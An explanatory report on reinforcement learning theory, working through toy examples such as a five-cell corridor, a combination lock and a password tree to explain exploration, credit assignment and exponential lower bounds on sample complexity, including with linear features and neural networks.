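# Exploration lower bounds in reinforcement learning and whether reward alone can train general agents

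## What does it mean to train an agent by reward alone?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns to act by trial and error. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a reward, a number that rates what happened. Over many attempts, the agent shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Ding's Princeton thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes the central idea as specifying what the agent should want but not how it should behave.

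In supervised learning, a program receives a fixed set of examples with the correct answers attached. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, points out three differences when the program has to act. Its actions determine which data it gets, it observes only the immediate reward although its goal is long-run reward, and it often performs badly while it learns.

Researchers have applied the method to board games, video games and robots, and more recently to language models, the programs behind chatbots. They disagree about how far it can go. Theorists have proved that in some environments every learner of this kind needs an impractically large number of attempts. Other researchers think reward is enough to produce general intelligence, and investors have funded a version of this idea. Ineffable Intelligence, a start-up whose cofounders include David Silver,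 is valued at $5 billion and pursues superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026).

### The learning loop in a five-cell corridor

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length survey, contains an example small enough to work through by hand. An agent can move up or down in a vertical column of five cells. The run ends when it enters the top or bottom cell. Entering the bottom cell gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. Suppose the agent starts in the centre.

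The agent's cell is the *state*, and up and down are the *actions*. States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another together make up a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard model of an environment. In the corridor every move succeeds, but on an icy floor "down" might move the agent up one time in ten, and the transition probabilities would include that chance. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The state therefore has to include everything about the past that matters for the future (chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). If the bottom cell had a locked door, the state would have to include whether the agent holds the key. Sometimes the agent sees only part of the state, called its *observation*, as when a robot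 in a maze sees only the wall in front of it.

A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, that picks an action in each state. "Always go down" and "flip a coin" are both policies. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, and the *horizon*, written H, is the number of actions in it. Here H is 4, and an agent that reaches an end cell early stays there and collects no more reward. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, so in this corridor it is either 0 or 1.

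The *value function* V gives the expected return from a state under some policy. The coin-flipper in the centre has a 1/4 chance of moving down twice in a row. With probability 1/2, its first two moves cancel out and leave it back in the centre with two actions left, which gives it another 1/4 chance. Its value is therefore 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/8. The *Q-function* gives the expected return if the agent takes a particular action now and follows the policy afterwards. For the coin-flipper, going down first gives 5/8 and going up first gives 1/8. An agent that had the Q-function of the best policy could act perfectly by picking the action with the larger number in each state.

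From the centre, an agent can move up once and then down three times and still reach the bottom within four actions. Under the best policy, moving up first and moving down first are both worth exactly 1, so the Q-function does not favour the shorter route. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, going down first is worth 0.9 and going up first is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73.

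Calculating all these numbers required knowing the corridor's layout, which a reinforcement learner doesn't know at the start. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to distinguish the classical theory of MDPs, which assumes a fully known model, from reinforcement learning, where the learner has to find out how the environment works by interacting with it.

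### Three difficulties: exploration, credit assignment, generalisation

One standard method, Q-learning, shows where the trouble lies. The learner keeps a table with one entry for each state and action, all zero at first. After each move it adjusts the entry for that move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and η is a step size. The update moves the entry towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

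Until the agent first enters the bottom cell, every update replaces zero with zero, so the agent learns nothing about which way to go. It has to find reward before it can learn from it, which is the problem of *exploration*. The problem is severe when the reward is *sparse*, meaning zero except on rare steps, as it is in the corridor. A common approach is to take the action that currently looks best most of the time and a random action otherwise. *Directed exploration* instead seeks out states and actions the agent knows little about, for example by adding a bonus to the reward for moves it has rarely tried.

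If the agent does reach the bottom and η is 1, the entry for "down" in the cell just above becomes 1. The entry for "down" in the centre is still zero and rises to 0.9 only when the agent next makes that move, so the information spreads back up the corridor one cell at a time. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) defines *credit assignment* as the problem of working out how much particular states and actions contributed to the final reward. This problem can be hard even when exploration is easy. A chess player with an evenly matched opponent gets plenty of wins and losses to learn from, but a single result at the end of a game does little to show which of forty moves contributed to it.

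*Generalisation* is the remaining difficulty. A table works for the corridor because the agent has to choose in only three cells. If the agent saw the corridor through a camera, hardly any image would occur twice, and a table with one row per image would stay almost empty. The learner then needs *function approximation*, which uses a formula with adjustable parameters, typically a neural network, to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. Murphy distinguishes this from generalisation across environments, as in a video game that generates a new level for every episode.

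These difficulties occur together, and Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019) say in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, a set of diagnostic tests for learning agents, that an efficient agent must deal with all of them at once. (They use the term "long-term consequences" for what this report calls credit assignment.) It is still useful to distinguish the difficulties when reading a proof or an experiment, because a method that removes one may leave the others.

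### What learning costs

The corridor makes learning look like a single expense, the number of episodes. In larger problems there are three, and they can come apart.

*Interaction* is the number of steps or episodes the agent spends in the environment. *Sample complexity* is the amount of interaction the agent needs before its policy is close to the best one. High sample complexity is often a serious problem for a physical robot, since every episode takes time and wears out parts.

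A *reward query* is a request for a score. In the corridor, the agent receives the reward with each move without having to ask. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that must accept a penalty to see a reward, and so must weigh the penalty against the value of the information. Language models face this problem in practice. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) notes that a score may require a human judge, a long program run, or a formal proof checker. A model could write a thousand draft proofs and send only ten to the checker.

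*Computation* is the work of turning experience into a policy and, in many cases, of producing the experience. If the environment is a simulated game, running each episode takes computation, and Kakade observes that the number of simulated samples is then a lower bound on the total computation. But even when a learner has all the data it needs, computing a good policy from it might be infeasible.

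### Bounds, worst cases and growth

Theorists express each requirement as a function of the problem's size (the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon) and two tolerances, ε and δ. The learned policy may fall short of the best one by at most ε, and δ is the allowed probability that learning fails.

An *upper bound* is a proof that a particular algorithm succeeds on every problem in a class within a stated amount of experience. A *lower bound* is a proof that every algorithm needs at least a stated amount of experience on at least one problem in the class. When the two bounds match, the amount of experience needed in the worst case is known.

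A lower bound of this kind applies to algorithms that must solve every problem of the class. No single, fully specified problem is hard in this sense, because some algorithm already has the answer built in. For example, a program that always moves down solves Murphy's corridor without learning anything, but it fails in the mirror-image corridor, where the reward is at the top. The bound therefore concerns how much experience a learner needs when it does not know which problem in the class it faces, and the worst case may differ between algorithms. Most problems in a class may be easy even if its lower bound is enormous.

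A bound is usually enormous because of how it grows with the horizon H. It is *polynomial* in the horizon if it grows like a fixed power of H, such as H³, and *exponential* if H is in the exponent, as in 2^H, the number of action sequences when there are two actions and H steps. At H = 10, H³ and 2^H are almost equal, at 1,000 and 1,024. At H = 50, they are 125,000 and roughly a million billion. Faster computers help little with exponential growth, since doubling their speed extends the feasible horizon by only one step when the bound is 2^H.

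Language models fit the same framework. Foster and colleagues describe a language model as a policy that maps a prompt to a response. If each token (a word or part of one) counts as a step, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the horizon is the number of tokens in the response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token responses.

### What counts as reward alone

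In *reward-only training*, a neural network starts with random weights (its adjustable numbers), which contain no knowledge of the task. It receives observations and a scalar reward (a single number), but no demonstrations, human data or hand-shaped reward.

The closest established term is *tabula rasa* learning, which *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses for learning without much prior knowledge, such as existing datasets or policies from earlier training. Reward-only training also excludes hints in the reward, which tabula rasa learning allows because the term describes only what the learner has before training.

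Few real systems meet the definition without qualification. Most receive some of the following.

| Help | What the learner gets | Corridor version | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped reward | Extra reward terms that guide it towards the goal | 0.1 for each step down | Outside help |
| Demonstrations | Records of someone doing the task | A recording of "down, down" | Outside help |
| Pretraining on human data | Weights that already encode human knowledge | A network trained on people's accounts of other corridors | Outside help |
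| Resets to chosen states | Episodes that begin partway through the task | Starting just above the bottom cell | Borderline |
| Known rules or a simulator | A way to work out consequences without acting | A map of the corridor | Borderline |
| Self-play opponents | Rivals that improve as the learner does | None; the corridor has no opponent | Borderline |

Shaped rewards are the hardest of these to define, because a person designs every reward. A reward is shaped if it is given for a way of reaching the goal rather than for the goal itself, though some cases will remain arguable. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto argue that a chess program should be rewarded for winning and not for capturing pieces, or it may learn to capture pieces and lose. Similarly, a reward for each metre a robot walks is plain if its designer wants the robot to cover distance, but shaped if the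 designer wants it to reach a particular door.

The textbook recommends putting prior knowledge into the initial policy or the initial value function, which is what pretraining does. Foster and colleagues note, for example, that a pretrained *base model*, the model from which reinforcement learning starts, may already have a sense of whether a proof or a program is at least syntactically valid. Ding writes that prior knowledge lets an agent explore more sensibly than one that starts from scratch. These are good engineering reasons to use pretraining, but they are also why it has to count as outside help when we ask what reward contributes by itself.

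The borderline cases include no human example of how to act, but they change the learner's access to the environment. Kakade ranks this access by strength. With the weakest access, the agent has one unbroken chain of experience and can never go back. The next level lets it reset to a start state drawn from a fixed distribution, as ordinary episodic training assumes. A stronger form is a simulator that the agent can query at any state. With the strongest access, the agent knows the rules completely, as in chess or Go, and lacks only the computation needed to work out how to act well.

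Resets to chosen states fall in the middle of this range. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) studies learners that may return to any state they have already visited. Its examples include Go-Explore, an agent for a very difficult Atari game, and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo with its successors. Resets are easy to provide in a simulated game, but a robot in a kitchen or a program negotiating with a customer cannot return to an earlier state. Self-play is similarly limited to tasks in which a copy of the learner makes a useful opponent. Any report of what a system learned from reward alone therefore has to state which of these borderline kinds of help it had.

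Even in the strictest version of training by reward alone, people choose the observations, the available actions, the network and the discount factor. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes choosing how to represent states and actions as "more art than science". The definition allows these choices because a learner could not begin without them.

### Two forms of the question

Could reward-only training produce a broadly capable agent? The question has one form about possibility and another about price.

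The question about possibility is whether some finite amount of reward-driven experience, however large, would be enough. In the corridor it would, since there are only sixteen sequences of four moves and the agent can try them all. The answer is less obvious for broad competence. The environment would have to present situations that require the full range of skills, the reward would have to distinguish skilled behaviour from unskilled, and the network would have to be able to represent a broadly competent policy.

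Even if reward alone can train an agent in principle, the interaction, reward queries and computation required may be impractical. A learner that needed 2^100 episodes and ran a billion of them every second would eventually succeed, but it would take about 40 trillion years. Lower bounds bear on how much of these resources training requires, beginning with the time an agent spends acting before it receives any reward.

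## How long must an agent explore before it finds the reward?

How long an agent searches for its first reward depends on how it chooses its next attempt and what it can observe along the way. Two small artificial problems, a lock and a tree, show how much each matters.

### The combination lock

A longer, harder version of Murphy's corridor has 51 positions, numbered 0 to 50, and two actions. At each position, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to position 0. The right action varies from position to position, and the agent doesn't know it in advance. An episode lasts 50 steps, and the only reward is a 1 for reaching position 50. The agent needs all 50 steps to get there, so exactly one sequence of actions earns the reward. Theorists call such a problem a *combination lock*. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces the idea back at least to work by Koenig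 and Simmons in the 1990s.

An agent that acts at random opens this lock about once every 2^50 (roughly 10^15) episodes. At a million episodes per second, the first success takes 36 years on average. With ten more positions, it takes over 36,000 years.

Now suppose the agent can see its position and records where each action led. In every episode, it heads for an action it has not yet tried. There are 51 × 2 = 102 pairs of position and action, and the agent tries at least one new pair in every episode that fails to open the lock. It therefore needs at most 102 episodes, or 51 × 2 × 50 = 5,100 steps. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) gives the same product of states, actions and horizon as a general bound for environments without randomness. The bound is slightly looser than necessary for this lock, where 51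 episodes are enough because one wrong try at a position leaves only the right action.

Many practical agents don't keep such notes. They mix the best-looking action with occasional random ones, which is called *ε-greedy* exploration, where ε is the probability of a random action. (This ε is unrelated to the tolerance ε in sample complexity bounds.) As in the corridor, the Q-values stay at zero until the agent first finds the reward. In a lock, as *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* explains, that takes the whole correct sequence. Until then all actions tie for best, so the agent's choice depends on how the program breaks ties. If it breaks them at random, the agent plays at random. If it always picks the same default action, the result is usually worse. For example, if ε is 0.1 and the default is right at 25 of the 50 positions, the agent moves forward with probability 0.95 at those positions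 and 0.05 at the others, so it opens the lock about once in 10^33 episodes.

Small rewards along the way can also mislead an agent. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) gives the example of a diver who moves left or right at each step while sinking one row down a grid. The diver can reach a chest in the far corner only by going right every time. Each move to the right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, where N is the number of steps, so the penalties for the whole dive total just 0.01. A greedy agent will still learn to go left, because it has experienced the penalties but not the chest. It lacks *deep exploration*, which values an action partly for what it will allow the agent to find out several steps later.

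ε-greedy does learn in a *bandit* problem, where each episode consists of a single action, though more slowly than the best methods. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) compares the methods by their *regret*, the total reward an agent loses while it is learning. Over T rounds, the regret of ε-greedy grows like T^(2/3) and that of better methods like √T. Over a million rounds that is 10,000 against 1,000, constants aside. In a combination lock, the regret of ε-greedy is exponential in the horizon, because the agent must take fifty correct actions in a row to reach the reward, while in a bandit it can try any option with a single action.

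The lock is also unusually hard because a mistake undoes all earlier progress. If a wrong action moved the agent back one position instead of to the start, and the episode were long enough, random play would reach position 50 in about 2,500 steps on average. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (Liu and Brunskill, 2018) shows more generally that random exploration is efficient in most grid mazes, where every move between squares can be reversed. It also argues that a simplified version of the Atari game Pong has this symmetry. *Montezuma's Revenge*, another Atari game, is more like the lock, because the player's character dies in traps and returns to the starting point.

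### Optimism about the unknown

Directed exploration generalizes the note-taking agent's approach. *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, an annotated bibliography, lists Kearns and Singh's 1998 proof that an agent can explore in polynomial time even if it can never reset the environment. Their algorithm, E3, divides the environment into a known part, where the agent has enough data to predict what its actions will do, and an unknown part. It then explicitly chooses whether to collect reward in the known part or head for the unknown part.

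R-max, which Brafman and Tennenholtz introduced in 2001, removes the need for that decision. As Strehl, Li and Littman (2009) describe it in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, the agent counts how often it has taken each action in each state. Once it has tried an action m times in a state, it estimates the action's reward and next-state probabilities from the averages it has recorded. Until then, it assumes the action is worth the most that any policy could earn. It computes the best policy for the resulting model, follows it, and recomputes whenever another action reaches m tries in some state.

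Unfamiliar actions look very valuable, so the computed policy leads the agent to them, even through a long chain of familiar states. In the lock, the agent would go through every position it had already solved and try something new at the next one.

The proof that R-max works considers two cases. If the agent's current policy rarely leads to an unfamiliar action, the agent's model is accurate for nearly everything the policy does. Since the model never seriously underrates an alternative, the policy must be close to the best one. If the policy often leads to unfamiliar actions, the agent soon gains another sample of one of them. This can happen at most m × S × A times, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions, which limits how long the agent can perform poorly.

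Algorithms that add exploration bonuses to the reward also need only a polynomial amount of exploration. All of these methods use optimism to make the agent plan its exploration, which is impossible with random actions.

A polynomial bound can still be very large. Strehl and colleagues prove that, ignoring logarithms, R-max acts poorly on at most about S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶) steps, where γ is the discount factor. For a lock with 51 positions, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.98 (roughly equivalent to a horizon of 50), the bound is 8 × 10^16 steps, slightly more than random play needs. R-max gains the advantage as the lock grows, because doubling the lock's length, and halving 1 − γ to match, multiplies the bound by about 250 and the number of steps random play needs by about 2 × 10^15. The bound is also loose here because it allows for random outcomes. Nothing in the lock is random, so R-max needs to try each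 action only once in each position, which takes the 5,100 steps calculated above.

### A tree that defeats every learner

Suppose a program accepts 50 keystrokes, each a 0 or a 1, and only then reports whether they form the password. The agent knows which keys it has pressed, so its state is the whole sequence so far. The environment is therefore a tree that splits in two at each step and ends in 2^50 leaves, only one of which gives the reward.

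| | Lock with visible positions | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 51 | About 2 × 10^15 |
| Chance that a random episode succeeds | 1 in 2^50 | 1 in 2^50 |
| Episodes needed by an agent with perfect notes | At most 102 | About 2^49 for an even chance |

The lock and the tree are equally hard for random play. The lock is much easier for an agent that keeps notes, even though the reward is equally sparse in both, because the agent observes its position number after every step and can tell whether the last action was right. In the tree, it gets no such sign until the end.

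Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any algorithm and any A and H, there is a deterministic environment in which the algorithm needs at least ⌈A^H/2⌉ − 1 episodes to have an even chance of returning an optimal policy. They also show that a single algorithm can solve every deterministic environment with that A and H in at most ⌈A^H/2⌉ episodes, so the lower bound is within one episode of exact.

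The proof places a single reward at random among all A^H action sequences. Until the agent finds it, every episode returns zero, which rules out only the sequence just tried. After n different sequences have failed, the agent has no information about which of the others has the reward. It can make one final guess, so its chance of ending up with the right sequence is at most (n + 1)/A^H. For that chance to reach one half, n must be at least A^H/2 − 1. Since this bound holds for a randomly placed reward, at least one fixed placement must be just as hard.

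Remembering which sequences it has tried helps the agent little in this tree. An agent that plays randomly sometimes repeats a sequence and needs about 0.69 × 2^50 episodes for an even chance of success, while one that never repeats a sequence needs 0.5 × 2^50, just over a quarter fewer. If the agent could also reset to chosen states, it could back up one step and try the neighbouring leaf. This would shorten each attempt from 50 steps to about two, but the number of leaves would stay the same.

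The combination lock and the tree are easy to confuse because people describe both by saying that the agent needs exponentially many episodes to find the reward. In the lock, this is true of random exploration but not of better algorithms, whereas in the tree it is true of every algorithm. Laidlaw and colleagues aim to explain why many benchmark games are far easier, using a measure they call the effective horizon.

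### What randomness adds to the bill

The lock and the tree contain no chance events, so one try of an action reveals everything about it. When outcomes are random, the agent has to repeat an action many times to estimate how good it is. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, work out what this costs when the environment is small enough to describe in a table. For each algorithm that meets the tolerances ε and δ, there is an environment in which the average number of episodes is at least of the order of

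(H³SA/ε²) × log(1/δ)

An existing algorithm matches this up to logarithmic factors, so the worst-case cost for such environments is essentially known.

In the hard environment, the agent must find the one combination of choices that is slightly better than the rest. It begins in a waiting state, where it may stay for a while before entering a tree and choosing a path to one of the leaves. There it takes one more action, which leads to a good state or a bad state with equal probability. For a single combination of leaving time, leaf and action, the chance of reaching the good state is slightly above one half. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step until the end of the episode, and the bad state gives none.

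For example, take a problem with 60 steps, two actions and 1,026 states. The agent can leave the waiting state at any of 20 times, the tree has 512 leaves, and each leaf offers two actions, which makes 20,480 combinations. Rewards start only at step 31, so waiting does not reduce the return, and the good state yields a total reward of 30. With ε = 1, the special combination leads to the good state with probability 56.7% instead of 50%, which raises the expected return from 15 to 17.

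The agent has to find out whether one of 20,480 coins comes up heads 57% of the time. With δ = 0.05, the proof shows that it needs about 84 flips per coin on average, or 1.7 million episodes. The published formula has rounder, weaker constants and gives 384,000. These numbers are for the version of the environment in which every coin is fair. Any policy is optimal there, but the agent can't safely stop until it has checked all the coins.

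The example also shows where the formula comes from. SA reflects the number of leaves and actions to check, and one factor of H comes from the choice of leaving time. The other two factors of H arise because the good state gives reward for a number of steps proportional to H, so a difference of ε in the return corresponds to a difference in probability of only about ε/H. Detecting a difference of p between two coins' probabilities of heads takes about 1/p² flips, which here gives H²/ε². Lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 therefore multiplies the amount of exploration required by 100. If the rules of the environment cannot change from one time step to the next, the leaving time stops mattering and H³ becomes H².

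### Exploring for a reward that comes later

A broadly capable agent would have to handle many goals. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) study an extreme version of this in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. The agent first explores without receiving any reward. It is then given a reward function, which may be chosen to make it perform badly, and must compute a near-optimal policy from the data it has collected, with no further interaction.

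For each state and time step in turn, the algorithm assigns a reward of 1 to being in that state at that time and 0 to everything else, then uses an ordinary reinforcement learning method to learn a policy for getting there. It then acts according to a random mixture of all these policies and uses the resulting data to estimate where each action leads. States that no policy can reach with more than a tiny probability don't need accurate estimates, since they contribute little to the return under any reward. For small ε, the algorithm needs about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors.

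Jin and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the order of H²S²A/ε², which is S times the exploration needed to learn for one known reward in the same setting. The extra factor of S comes from having to learn the probability of reaching each next state. Suppose that each action in some state leads to any of 1,000 next states with almost equal probability. If the agent knows the reward function, it needs only one number per action, the average reward that follows. If the reward function may be anything, the agent needs all 1,000 probabilities, because rewards might be highest in exactly the next states whose probabilities the agent misjudged. The proof places many such states at the bottom of a tree. For any one of them, there is a reward that requires the agent to go there and act well, so the agent must have learned about them all.

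*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) raises the lower bound to the order of H³S²A/ε² for environments whose rules may change from step to step. In the proof, the agent can wait at the start, much as in the loaded-coin problem, so it has a different set of probabilities to learn for each time it might leave. The bound matches the best known algorithms up to logarithmic factors. In an environment with 1,026 states, preparing for any reward therefore takes about a thousand times as much exploration as learning for one reward, ignoring constants.

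An agent can need much less exploration to prepare for many rewards than for every possible reward. Ridel and Cohen show that if the later reward will come from a list fixed in advance, with length polynomial in S, A and H, the extra factor of S disappears from the main term of the exploration required. On these results, the large increase in exploration comes from having to know the environment precisely enough for any possible reward, rather than from having many goals. The agent gets most of that knowledge by observing where its actions lead, and Jin and colleagues remark that learning the reward itself is typically not the statistical obstacle.

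### Counting states

The polynomial bounds for lock-like problems, for loaded coins and for reward-free exploration all contain S, the number of states. Kakade noted in 2003 that such a dependence is acceptable in small environments but that in many realistic ones the number of states is prohibitively large or infinite. A control panel with 100 on/off switches has 2^100 states, about 10^30, and so does a black-and-white image ten pixels wide and ten high. Text has the same shape as the password tree, since two different sequences of tokens never lead to the same state. (The comparison exaggerates the difficulty of writing, since a prompt usually has many good responses and not one.)

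With this many states, the loaded-coin bound can grow exponentially with the horizon. In their general theorem, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues replace S with the smaller of S and A^(H/3 − 2). With four actions and 60 steps, the second quantity is 4^18, or about 69 billion. Formulas like H³SA/ε² are therefore reassuring only if S is modest.

Kakade discusses methods by Kearns, Mansour and Ng that need a number of samples independent of the number of states, S, provided the agent has a simulator it can query at any state. But the number of samples is exponential in the horizon, which Kakade calls an "important, yet harsh, tradeoff". With no further knowledge of the environment, the samples an agent needs grow with either the number of states or the number of action sequences, and both are enormous in a rich environment with a long horizon.

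The amount of exploration needed depends, though, on how many states the agent has to tell apart, which can be far fewer than exist. If only one of the 100 switches does anything, two states are enough. Strehl and colleagues list several kinds of structure that reduce sample complexity exponentially, such as states made up of separate variables that each depend on only a few others. An agent can exploit such structure if it knows about it beforehand, just as the agent in the lock could ignore the rest of its history because it could see its position number. An agent that starts from raw observations has to discover which differences matter, and lower bounds for linear features show that even a good description of the states may not reduce the exploration needed.

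## Do good features or large networks remove the exponential cost?

An agent that generalises well might master the 100-switch panel after seeing only a few of its settings. Theorists study the simplest version of this idea, in which the agent receives a list of d numbers, called *features* and written φ(s, a), for each state and action. If the Q-function is a weighted sum of these features, the agent has only d weights to learn, however many states there are.

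Good features work well in supervised learning. A program that predicts house prices as a weighted sum of 100 features needs about 100 examples if the prices contain no noise, because each example gives one equation for the 100 unknown weights. With noise, the program needs more examples, but the number stays roughly proportional to the number of features.

*Realizability* is the assumption that some choice of weights gives exactly the right answer. In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) showed that assumptions of this kind do not make reinforcement learning as sample-efficient as regression. Later papers ruled out most of the remaining exceptions.

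### Why an episode teaches less than an example

Du and colleagues give an example with a single feature. In the 50-keystroke password tree, the feature is +1 for key 1 and −1 for key 0, and the agent presses whichever key gives the larger product of weight and feature. Fifty weights, one per step and each +1 or −1, then represent the best policy perfectly. But each weight encodes one key of the password, so the weights are as hard to find as the password itself.

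In supervised learning, one labelled example tests every candidate at once, since the program can compare each candidate's prediction with the label. In reinforcement learning, an episode tests only the policies that would have taken the same actions. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) shows that the number of episodes needed in the worst case is therefore proportional to the number of action sequences, state-action pairs or candidate policies, whichever is smallest. The number of examples needed in supervised learning grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With a million candidates, that is a factor of about 14, compared with up to a million in reinforcement learning.

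A simple Q-function is a stronger assumption than a simple policy, because a Q-function also specifies how much each action is worth. But the agent lacks labels to fit it to, except at the last step, where the label is the reward. At earlier steps, the correct label for an action is the return from taking it and then acting optimally, which the agent doesn't yet know how to do.

### Features that are nearly right

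Du and colleagues' main theorem is about features that represent the Q-function approximately. They again use the tree with one rewarded leaf and look for features that approximate its Q-function well but contain no information about where the reward is.

In three dimensions, at most three arrows can be at right angles to one another. If the angles only have to be close to 90 degrees, more arrows fit, and the number grows exponentially with the dimension. The *inner product* of two arrows, the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, is zero when they are at right angles. In d dimensions, at least e^(γ²d/8) arrows of length 1 can fit so that every two of them have an inner product between −γ and γ. This follows from the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, and a set of that many arrows drawn at random almost always meets the condition.

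Each sequence of keystrokes can be given its own random vector as its features. With γ = 0.1, about 28,000 dimensions are enough for all 2^50 complete passwords.

If the password begins 0110, the true Q-value at the fourth step is 1 for the sequence 0110 and 0 for every other sequence of four keys. We can use the arrow for 0110 as the weights for this step. The weighted sum for any sequence is then the inner product of its arrow with the arrow for 0110, which is 1 for 0110 and between −0.1 and 0.1 for the others. Using the arrow for the correct sequence so far works in the same way at each of the 50 steps, so the features represent the Q-function to within 0.1 everywhere.

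The agent knows all the arrows, but they have nothing to do with the password. For every possible password, there are weights that fit equally well, so the search takes as long as it did without features. A regression with 28,000 features would need about 28,000 examples, while the agent still needs 2^49 episodes, or roughly 560 trillion, for an even chance of success.

Du and colleagues prove that, in general, the agent needs at least on the order of the smallest of S, 2^H and e^(dξ²/16) episodes, where ξ is the error of the features. This holds even if the features fit the Q-function of every policy, and even if the agent knows in advance where every action leads. Only the reward's position is unknown, so the difficulty does not come from mapping the environment.

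### Features that are exactly right

The construction depends on the features being slightly wrong. Wen and Van Roy showed in 2013 that with exact features, an agent in a fully deterministic environment acts suboptimally at most d times, however many episodes it plays. Roughly, each time the agent earns less than it predicted, it gets a new exact equation for the weights, and d such equations determine them.

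*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) proves that a little randomness is enough to undo this. Its environment is a tree with exponentially many actions, each assigned a vector nearly orthogonal to the others, and one secret action is best in every state. The secret action gives its reward immediately, and no more reward follows in that episode. Any other new action leads one step deeper into the tree and gives no reward until the last step, where the reward is 0 or 1 at random.

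At the first step, the secret action is better than the others by at least 1/4, but the values shrink by a constant factor with each further step. If they halve each time, 1/4 becomes about 2 in 10 billion after 30 steps. An agent that hasn't guessed the secret action has to identify it from last-step rewards that are about that rare. Weisz and colleagues conclude that any method needs a number of queries exponential in either d or H, even with a simulator it can query at any state. Regression that works backwards from the last step eventually succeeds, but their guarantee for it requires about H⁵d^(H+1)/ε² queries.

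Few real problems have exponentially many actions at each step. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz and Szepesvári, 2021) shows that the exponential bound already holds when the number of actions is on the order of d^(1/4) or √H, whichever is smaller. With d = 10,000 features and a horizon of H = 100, both are 10. The bound does require the number of actions to grow with the problem. If it stays fixed and the features represent the best achievable value of each state, a planner called TensorPlan needs only polynomially many queries.

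Without a simulator, the number of tries needed remains exponential even if the tiny differences at the end of the episode are removed. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021) prove this in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, assuming that the best action in every state beats the second-best by a fixed margin, so that a modest number of tries can tell them apart. Du and colleagues prove that the same margin makes the problem easy for an agent with a simulator.

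Their environment has m ordinary states and m actions, both numbered 1 to m, and an end state. Taking action 7, for example, in any ordinary state other than state 7 leads to state 7 with a probability between 1/6 and 1/2, and otherwise to the end state, where no more reward is available. One secret action doesn't follow this rule, and it is the best action in every ordinary state by a margin of at least 1/24. Until the last step, the effects and rewards of the other actions don't depend on which action is the secret one.

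The agent can therefore learn about the secret action only by guessing it or by surviving to the last step, where the rewards of nearly all actions depend on it. With 10,000 features, m can be about 10^15. With 50 steps, the agent's chance of surviving to the last one is at most 1 in 2^49. A simulator would let the agent start at the last step, where it could calculate all the weights from about 10,000 well-chosen queries using simple algebra.

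| Source | What the features represent | Setting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and Van Roy | Best Q-function, exactly | No randomness | Polynomial |
| Du and colleagues | Every policy's Q-function, approximately | No randomness, two actions | Exponential |
| Weisz and colleagues | Best Q-function, exactly | Simulator, exponentially many actions | Exponential |
| Weisz and Szepesvári | Best Q-function, exactly | Simulator, slowly growing number of actions | Exponential |
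| Du and colleagues | Best Q-function, exactly, with a margin | Simulator | Polynomial |
| Wang and colleagues | Best Q-function, exactly, with a margin | Ordinary episodes, exponentially many actions | Exponential |

*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) recovers the exponential bounds for exact features, with and without a margin, from a general measure of how hard a class of decision problems is. A review in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) still describes the exponential bound as robust to changes in the assumptions.

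### What a larger network changes

The same bounds cover neural networks. The last layer of a network usually computes a weighted sum of outputs from earlier layers, which are features in the sense used here. A large network can also represent linear functions, so a learner that knows only that some setting of the network fits the Q-function must handle every linear case, including the hard ones. Enlarging the network makes a good fit more likely to exist, but it also gives the learner more candidate functions to tell apart.

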